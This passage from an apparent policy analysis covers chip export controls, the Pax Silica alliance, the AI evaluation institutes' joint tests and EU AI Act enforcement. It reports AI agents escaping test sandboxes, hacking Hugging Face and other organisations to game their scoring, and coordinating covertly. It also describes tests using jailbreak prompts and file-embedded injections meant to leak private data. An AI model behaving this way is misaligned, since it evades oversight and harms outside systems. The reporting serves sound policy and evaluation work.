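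Allies complained about Biden's approach too. In his last week in office, his administration issued a rule that would have let 18 close partners buy AI chips freely while limiting most other countries. Germany and France were among the 18, but Poland, Portugal and Greece were not, which split the EU's single market. Trump's officials withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

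### What the controls have achieved and what they cost

The controls appear to have limited the number of AI chips China can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. He has an interest in showing that his policy works, but the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek made a similar point in 2024, saying that his firm's problem was the chip embargo rather than money.

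Export controls have not kept China from making advanced chips or strong AI models. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor far more advanced than American officials had hoped to allow. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the processor with older DUV machines. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 of the slower Nvidia chips that were legal to export until October 2023. In both cases, Chinese companies used goods they could buy before the rules covered them. Advance notice also let Chinese customers order machines from ASML before the Dutch rules took effect, which partly explains why China's share of the company's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

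Smuggling also weakens the controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The width of that range reflects how little is known about the scale of smuggling. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) links to a November 2026 report that leading Chinese models had been trained on restricted Nvidia chips.

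The long-term effect is the hardest to judge. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had yet to make a working chip. Critics say the controls pushed China into such projects. But Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal well before 2022, so the controls probably added urgency and customers to an existing effort.

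The costs are easier to see. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that American suppliers of Chinese companies under export controls had lost about $130 billion in market value. They found no sign that the suppliers had replaced the lost business with customers at home or in friendlier countries. For allies, the larger danger may be retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks, according to Gore-Langton. Gore-Langton warns that ending maintenance of ASML's machines in China could cause a similar disruption to a large part of global chip production.

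### The origin and membership of Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica to organise the rest of the supply chain, from minerals and energy to factories and data centres. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel and Singapore adopted its first declaration in Washington in December 2025, while the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*.

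Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) quotes Helberg telling the Financial Times that "there's no grouping that's purpose-built to manage the AI economy." He presented Pax Silica as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, whose emphasis on "digital sovereignty" he thought would lead countries to duplicate one another's investments. He also had a national aim, saying in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the United States had to make American-led systems "the global default".

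The first text of the declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, included a paragraph recalling Trump's call for a new era of American-led economic diplomacy. A copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on a Lithuanian government site opens without that paragraph. Omitting it would have made the declaration easier to sign for governments whose voters dislike Trump.

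Membership grew quickly. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reports that the EU joined at a summit in June 2026 along with three of its member states (Germany, the Netherlands and Greece), five Latin American countries (Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile and Argentina) and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 24. At the same summit, 35 countries signed a looser declaration on AI's opportunities, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

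Guey and colleagues found that Western-led AI bodies tend to choose members by shared values. Pax Silica does not fit that pattern, since it includes Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, none of them a democracy. The Gulf states have capital and energy to offer, and Kazakhstan has minerals.

The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration three weeks after the European Commission proposed its technological sovereignty package, and less than two weeks after Washington had cut off Anthropic's models. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that such international cooperation will contribute to European technological sovereignty. France disagreed and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper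 Global Times. The Commission answered that the declaration is political and not legally binding.

Dutch ministers joined Pax Silica for a more tactical reason, hoping that a reputation as a reliable partner would help persuade Congress to leave ASML alone. They had waited so that they could join alongside other Europeans. They had just blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, the company that runs the Dutch system for logging in to government services. Membership committed them to so little that they could join while resisting American influence elsewhere.

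### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten of the members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed alongside the United States, Britain, Israel, Australia, India, Singapore, Japan and South Korea.

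The declaration covers more than the chip controls do. Its "sensitive technologies" include software, materials and know-how as well as components, and its "critical infrastructure" includes ports, power and communications networks. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* that the signatories say they will do more to protect AI technology that would give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage. They also promise to coordinate against economic coercion and to rely less on vulnerable suppliers, though the text does not name China.

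Five working groups are to cover innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. The declaration contains no common list of controlled goods and no binding joint limits on exports to China, as *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out. A signatory could therefore comply without changing any of its laws.

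Little of Pax Silica's funding is certain either. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids, worth up to $50 million, for a system that would verify cargo cryptographically, starting in Panama, and speed honest traders through customs. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a commentary for the think tank ORF America, suggests that the system's tracking data could also help officials enforce export controls on chips. If the system works, it would give Pax Silica a practical function that no declaration provides. By 17 November there was no public record that anyone had won the contract.

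### European objections to the second text

In the days before the signing, EU governments objected to the draft's vague definitions, its treatment of superintelligence, and the risk that it would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Vague definitions could themselves limit that freedom. If a government has promised to protect "digital platforms" as critical infrastructure, Washington could argue that a fine on an American platform breaks the promise.

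Freitas de Sousa (2026), in *União Europeia com reservas em relação à Pax Silica*, adds that earlier American attempts to restrict partners' access to advanced AI worried Europeans. The draft asked them to treat supply-chain security as a shared responsibility, five months after the US Commerce Department had exempted no ally from its order on AI models. The Dutch government also feared that ASML would come to serve American foreign policy.

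Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, but it is unclear whether they did. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still described the signatories as the United States and nine partners. This suggests that the Europeans had not yet signed, although the newspaper may have repeated the original number. The article called the group "an exclusive small circle". China's foreign ministry made the same complaint, and Beijing has proposed a more open body of its own.

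### India's accession and the Philippine protests

India was absent from the first group and joined in February 2026. At the ceremony in New Delhi, Helberg said that allies faced daily "economic coercion and blackmail" and that the signatories were saying no to "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. The United States had itself put economic pressure on India with tariffs imposed in August 2025. It had agreed to cut them only weeks before the ceremony, and the better trade terms probably made it easier for Narendra Modi's government to sign. India later signed the San Francisco Declaration before the EU did, which supports the polling evidence that Indians distrust Washington less than Europeans do.

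The Philippines had joined by June, but the agreement faces local opposition there. The government agreed to host an industrial hub in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, covering an area of some 3,000 football fields. Officials estimate that the hub would use up to 90 million litres of water a day. More than 70 organisations have formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people have protested. Maxwell reports that farmers and activists say the hub would strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of indigenous Ayta people. Putnam's broad idea of ratification fits this case, because residents who never voted on the agreement could still prevent the government from carrying it out. American officials face similar opposition at home. San Francisco had temporarily stopped approving new data centres a month before diplomats met there to sign the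 declaration.

### What small groups can do, and the case against them

Larger bodies have struggled to control chip equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on lists of sensitive exports, decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could still block any new entry after it invaded Ukraine. The three governments that mattered for chip equipment bypassed the arrangement and had rules in force within a year. They could negotiate in private, and each could use existing powers, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty.

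Pax Silica has given up part of that advantage by growing. It has more members than the chip deal but requires less of them, and in Kydd's terms a government reveals little about its intentions by joining when membership requires almost nothing of it. Bean defends the design, in which each partner deals mainly with Washington, because it lets the United States use what each country does best. He thinks both American parties share the initiative's aim, but he finds few tangible results and says it needs real projects to last. Like Pax Silica, the Trade and Technology Council had working groups and no binding rules, and it lapsed when ministers stopped calling meetings. Nothing in Pax Silica's design would prevent the same thing if Helberg's successor had other priorities.

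Critics also object to who is left out. Most countries have no say over who may buy advanced chips, and even Canada and Mexico are not members of Pax Silica. This is a serious objection to basing global AI rules on either arrangement. It matters less if the aim is only to delay a military rival, because that does not require the consent of countries that make no chipmaking equipment.

The dependence on American pressure is a more practical weakness. That pressure helped produce the Dutch rules and helps keep them in force, but it works only while ASML needs American parts and Dutch officials believe that cooperating spares them something worse. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the Netherlands will have restricted its most valuable company for three years and still lost the right to decide where the company's older machines go. Other allies would then have less reason to write their own controls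 when Washington next asks, and European manufacturers would have a stronger incentive to replace the American parts that give Washington leverage over them.

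## The international network of AI safety institutes

Since November 2024, nine countries and the EU have used the international network of AI safety institutes to compare ways of testing AI models. Unlike the Dutch chip controls, the network does not depend on American pressure. The United States helped found it under Joe Biden and has stayed in it under Donald Trump, although American testers took no part in its second and third joint exercises.

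### What an institute does

An AI safety institute gives a government its own engineers to examine advanced models, so that officials need not rely on what developers tell them. Typically, a developer gives the institute access to a model, sometimes before release. The engineers test whether the model has dangerous skills, for example by asking it to break into a simulated company network, and try to get around its safeguards. They then report their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix.

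Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, to give their governments the technical capacity to evaluate the best models, as TIME reported. Britain put its institute in the science and technology ministry, and the United States chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Neither government passed a law to establish its institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute therefore cannot compel a company to hand over a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. They also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with attracting leading researchers while paying less than the private sector.

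### Who belongs to the network

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the network in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement and were potential members, but Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken instead announced Kenya as the final member, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy take part only through the EU's AI Office, and India is not a member.

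The network has no treaty or standing secretariat. One member coordinates its work, and each lends its own staff. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the United States was the first chair, and the first priorities were AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

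### New names under a new administration

Both founding institutes had "safety" removed from their names in 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. In June Lutnick turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with orders to work on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. The National (2026) reported that NIST also removed "safety" from its AI consortium's name a year later to carry out Trump's AI action plan.

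The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when its members met in San Diego and renamed it after "measurement, evaluation and science". *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) quotes a draft document that called the change a "re-focus". Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

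CAISI hosted that meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explains that CAISI remains a member to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". These reasons gave American officials a case for membership that an administration hostile to multilateral bodies could accept.

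In 2026 the members planned to meet in New Delhi in February, and in July they met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), written after the Seoul meeting, still lists all ten members, including the United States. The United States has contributed less than its place on that list suggests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* names only Canada, the EU, France and Singapore as the members who wrote for this year's series of posts on good practice.

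### The joint tests

The network has run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test models together. Every member except the United States took part in the second and third.

| Exercise | Led by | Models tested | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a knowledge test in 14 languages |
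| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Four unnamed models | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 English prompts into nine other languages, including French and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, invasions of privacy or theft of intellectual property, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, found safeguards slightly weaker outside English, with rates of acceptable answers within about 10 to 15 percent of the English rate. Safeguards were weakest against prompts that tried to trick the model. In Malay, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes warned the user but then gave part of the harmful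 instructions, so a tester who looked only for a warning would have counted those answers as safe.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving someone else's chat history. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 percent for the larger agent and 23 percent for the smaller one.

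Those rates are a poor measure of safety because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canadian testers found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The testers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

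### How small choices change a score

The first exercise best shows how much results depend on method. Three institutes gave the same model the same set of school mathematics problems. The American team scored it at 96.4 percent, the British at 94.8 and the Singaporean at 89.9. After sharing code and reading one another's transcripts, they traced the differences to how much text the model could write while reasoning and how the testing software extracted the final answer from it. With these settings aligned, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

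The gap was wider in the reading test, though no team had made a mistake. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The three tests measured slightly different things, since the American score is closer to the best the model can do and the other two are closer to what it does with little help.

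If the test had measured hacking skill and the three governments had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80, the United States would have had to restrict this one, while Britain and Singapore could have allowed it without breaking the agreement. A country that wanted to favour its own developers could also choose the weaker instructions and truthfully say it had run the agreed test. An agreement based on test scores therefore has to specify the method as well as the threshold.

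Tests of AI agents can go wrong in more ways. In the hacking tests, which Britain led, the test environment malfunctioned on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the agents failed, so it may have caused some of the failures. Many testers also use one model to grade another, because human graders are slow and expensive. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two grading models disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 percent of cases and were more lenient in most languages. Seah and colleagues' summary also contradicts their detailed results. In the detailed results, Model E got worse at hacking tasks as the testers made its output more random, while Model F was barely affected, but the summary reverses the two.

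Early in 2026 the institutes published eight principles they agreed on, including that evaluators should report their methods and their uncertainty. They could not agree on how flexible a common reporting template should be, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) issued its first full guidance, which builds on a NIST draft. It advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but to vary the instructions if they want to know the most a model can do, and to record each change. The guidance covers only automatically graded tests. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents and studies of whether a model helps people do harm, although these reveal the most about the dangers that led governments to found the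 institutes.

### Testing before release

Britain and the United States work together more closely than the network as a whole does. They signed a memorandum on joint testing in April 2024, and later that year their institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They also use each other's software. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, evaluators in the United States use Inspect, the British institute's testing program. The British-led hacking exercise ran on code from CAISI, even though the United States was not part of the exercise.

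Access to unreleased models has been less certain. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says officials wanted to be sure that US systems were secure first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) notes that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, so British access was already uncertain.

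The administration dropped the request 17 days later, according to a Telegraph report cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither company nor the White House had commented by then, and the reason for the reversal is not public. Lutnick had needed a formal letter to cut off foreign users in June, but this time a request was enough because the companies were never under any obligation to Britain.

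Two days after the reversal, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership, agreeing to share information on frontier models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This pools expertise but does not replace access to American companies, which make the most capable models.

CAISI's position within the US government is also uncertain. It has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But Trump's June order on early access to models put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave NIST only a consultative role (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The White House finalised the resulting voluntary tests of hacking ability in August, according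 to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American officials who work most closely with Britain may therefore not be the ones who decide what Britain sees.

Britain's AI Security Institute recently compared the hacking skills of closed models, which only their developers can run, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap holds, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in June could be freely available between October and January, so defenders would have about that long to fix the weaknesses it can exploit. An order like Lutnick's could then only delay foreign access to such abilities.

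The institute can download open models without anyone's permission and can test closed ones once they are on sale. If it lost early access, it could still do this kind of work, but it would learn what the newest models can do only after their developers had released them.

### Why the cooperation continued

Low visibility probably helped the network survive. Few voters have heard of it, so a politician gains little by leaving it, and the new name removed a word the administration disliked. The September episode supports this explanation, because the White House intervened in the part of the work that had become important to national security and left the network alone. But the Trade and Technology Council lapsed even though few voters had heard of it either.

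The absence of binding duties also doesn't explain much on its own, since the council had none either. The difference is more that the council depended on ministers to keep its work going, while the network needs only a few technical officials. They meet alongside conferences that many of them would attend anyway, and any member can organise the work. When American testers stayed away, Singapore and Britain still ran the exercises.

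There is good evidence that the same people kept the work going. Of the 46 contributors named in the report on the second exercise, 33 also appear in the report on the third. Keohane valued this kind of working-level contact. None of those people represented the United States, however, so personal ties better explain why the other members carried on than why the United States stayed.

Technical need explains more of the American decision. No single institute has native speakers of Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili on hand, and none can tell from its own results alone whether its settings have distorted a score. Washington also gains influence with little effort, because the network's guidance rests largely on an American draft and evaluators in nine other jurisdictions may end up using methods that American officials designed.

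### Whether it survived by giving up its purpose

Critics can argue that the network lasted because it stopped trying to influence AI companies. Before the first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended that members seek agreement on standards for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Two years later, the network's main product is advice for outside evaluators on running automated tests, and it doesn't require any developer to change anything.

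That is a fair description of the result, but the network had less to give up than the argument implies. Its members were technical bodies from the start, and most had no power over companies to pool. The network gave up an ambition that had partly come from others. Its methods could still constrain developers through rules made by others. The guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and agreed methods would make it easier to tell whether a company had met that requirement.

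Pre-release testing comes closer to governance in the sense used here, because developers have fixed weaknesses that testers found. But the White House interrupted this testing with a request. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) recommends that the United States and Britain share their test results with more countries. This would spread the benefit, but testing would still depend on American consent. A British law could give the institute a right to test models before companies sell them in Britain, but it would not settle what an American company should do if the British government demanded a model that the US government had told it to withhold.

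## The EU AI Act applied to American companies

Britain's institute can test unreleased American models only if their developers agree. The European Commission has had legal powers over the same developers since 2 August 2026, when it began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. By early December it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke into other organisations, but it had not opened a formal case or fined anyone.

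### How a European rule reaches a company in California

The EU controls entry to a market of about 450 million people, so it can require companies to follow its rules in order to sell there. Companies often then apply the European rule everywhere, because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American developer earns €500 million a year in Europe and would spend €50 million to comply with the AI Act, so it stays in the market. If a separate European version would cost another €80 million a year, and following the Act worldwide would cost only another €30 million, the company will follow it worldwide. If the separate version would cost just €10 million, Americans will get the less regulated product.

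Bradford lists five conditions for the Brussels Effect. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also protect people or goods that cannot move away, which includes European consumers but not investors' money. Finally, the product must be hard to split into regional versions.

AI models only partly meet the last condition. A developer usually trains one model and guards one set of weights, so it can't easily protect them to a higher standard for Europe alone, and a safety test it runs for EU regulators benefits people everywhere. But it can much more easily withhold a product from Europe. Meta's licences for some Llama models, for instance, denied EU companies the right to use the versions that handle images. A company can also keep its strongest model for internal use, where a rule about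 selling constrains it less.

Many governments copied the EU's data protection law, and the Council of the EU says the AI Act could set a global standard in the same way. That looks less likely than it did when the Act passed in 2024. According to CERRE, middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore favour soft law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found the Act had gone from a blueprint to a cautionary tale.

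### What the most capable models must do

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as inferring people's political opinions from biometric data. It puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and medicine, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every company that sells such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most of these companies that are based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

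Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the leading American models exceed. Article 55 gives their developers four further duties:

- **Evaluation.** They must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
- **Risk reduction.** They must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.
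- **Incident reporting.** They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
- **Security.** They must protect the model and the buildings and computers that hold it.

The Act leaves developers to propose their own limits on how dangerous a model can be and still be sold, and the AI Office judges whether those limits are good enough.

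### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it meets the duties, as Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains.

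The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must write a framework for managing those risks, send the AI Office a report on each model, and usually let outside evaluators test the model. The deadline for a first report of a serious incident is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

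Parts of the text are still unclear. The European Commission's guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), came out more than a year after the code and is largely about one measure, which requires companies to decide who oversees each risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who checks that the system works.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, along with Europe's Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer signed.

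The American companies signed the code even though their government had objected to the draft in a letter to the Commission that April. This suggests that access to the European market mattered more to them than Washington's disapproval. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety frameworks, so some of their promises required no change in policy, which Keohane would call harmony. Under the code, a regulator can now ask whether they are keeping to those frameworks.

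### The Commission's powers

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It still lacked that power in May 2026, when officials wanted access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic that were skilled at hacking. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was willing to talk and that Anthropic was harder to deal with. In *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, LaCasse wrote that it was uncertain whether EU regulators would get access to such models at all.

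The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the new powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Ask for documents and answers | First sent on 24 August |
| Repeat request | Ask again, with a fine for not answering | No fine announced |
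| Evaluation | Test the model | None announced |
| Corrective measures | Require changes, or restrict or withdraw the model | None announced |
| Fine for breaking the rules | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that a wrong or incomplete answer can also lead to a fine. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

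Losing access to the European market would usually cost a company more than a fine. A company with €20 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from Europe, would lose €4 billion a year, nearly seven times the largest fine it could face. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market is therefore a stronger threat than its power to fine, but using it would also cut off European users, as Washington did in June.

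Enforcement also depends on staff. The AI Office was adding 38 people at the end of July, according to Fortune (2026), and can interview company employees and take confidential tips from whistleblowers. Uuk puts the office's AI safety unit at only about 40 people. The European Commission's *Call for participants* indicates that in November the office was still asking experts how to conduct "embedded evaluations", which take place while the riskiest models are being developed. Until the office can run such tests itself, it has to rely heavily on what the companies report.

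### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but The Next Web reported that they got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

OpenAI said the agents had been trying to steal the hidden answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, thought their main aim had been to learn how the test was scored. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three outside organisations during tests.

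Both companies informed EU officials about the incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already in talks with them on 31 July. The companies were therefore cooperating before the Commission could punish them for staying silent.

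The Commission sent its first formal requests three weeks after gaining its powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that those companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. That range makes it harder to argue that the Commission was singling out Americans.

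The European Commission then requested information about the break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Independent scientists who advise the AI Office contributed questions, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

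On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the law covers a test that went wrong

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites say this exemption covers the break-ins, because both companies' agents escaped during tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

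The Commission has a stronger argument if it focuses on the models the companies sell. A developer that offers a model in Europe must assess the risk of losing control of it, and an escape during testing is strong evidence about that risk. If the company left its risk assessment unchanged after an escape, the failure would concern a model on the market, not only an experiment. The question about what the companies had changed since the break-ins fits this argument. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but that claim goes further and is easier to challenge.

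The EU AI Act has a gap for models that companies use only internally. A company could run a dangerous model for months without offering it to any European, and AI agents running on it could still attack European computers over the internet. The Commission could then question the company about its other models but would struggle to regulate the one that did the damage.

European politicians disagree about whether the EU's AI rules and their enforcement are adequate. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of Ursula von der Leyen, has said enforcement falls short of what he would like. Other members want to add rules on who pays for harm caused by AI.

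### Who delayed the high-risk rules

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Trump administration wanted weaker rules. Vice-President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and that August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November 2025, days before the Commission proposed the amendment, an EU official told the Financial Times that the EU had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the administration.

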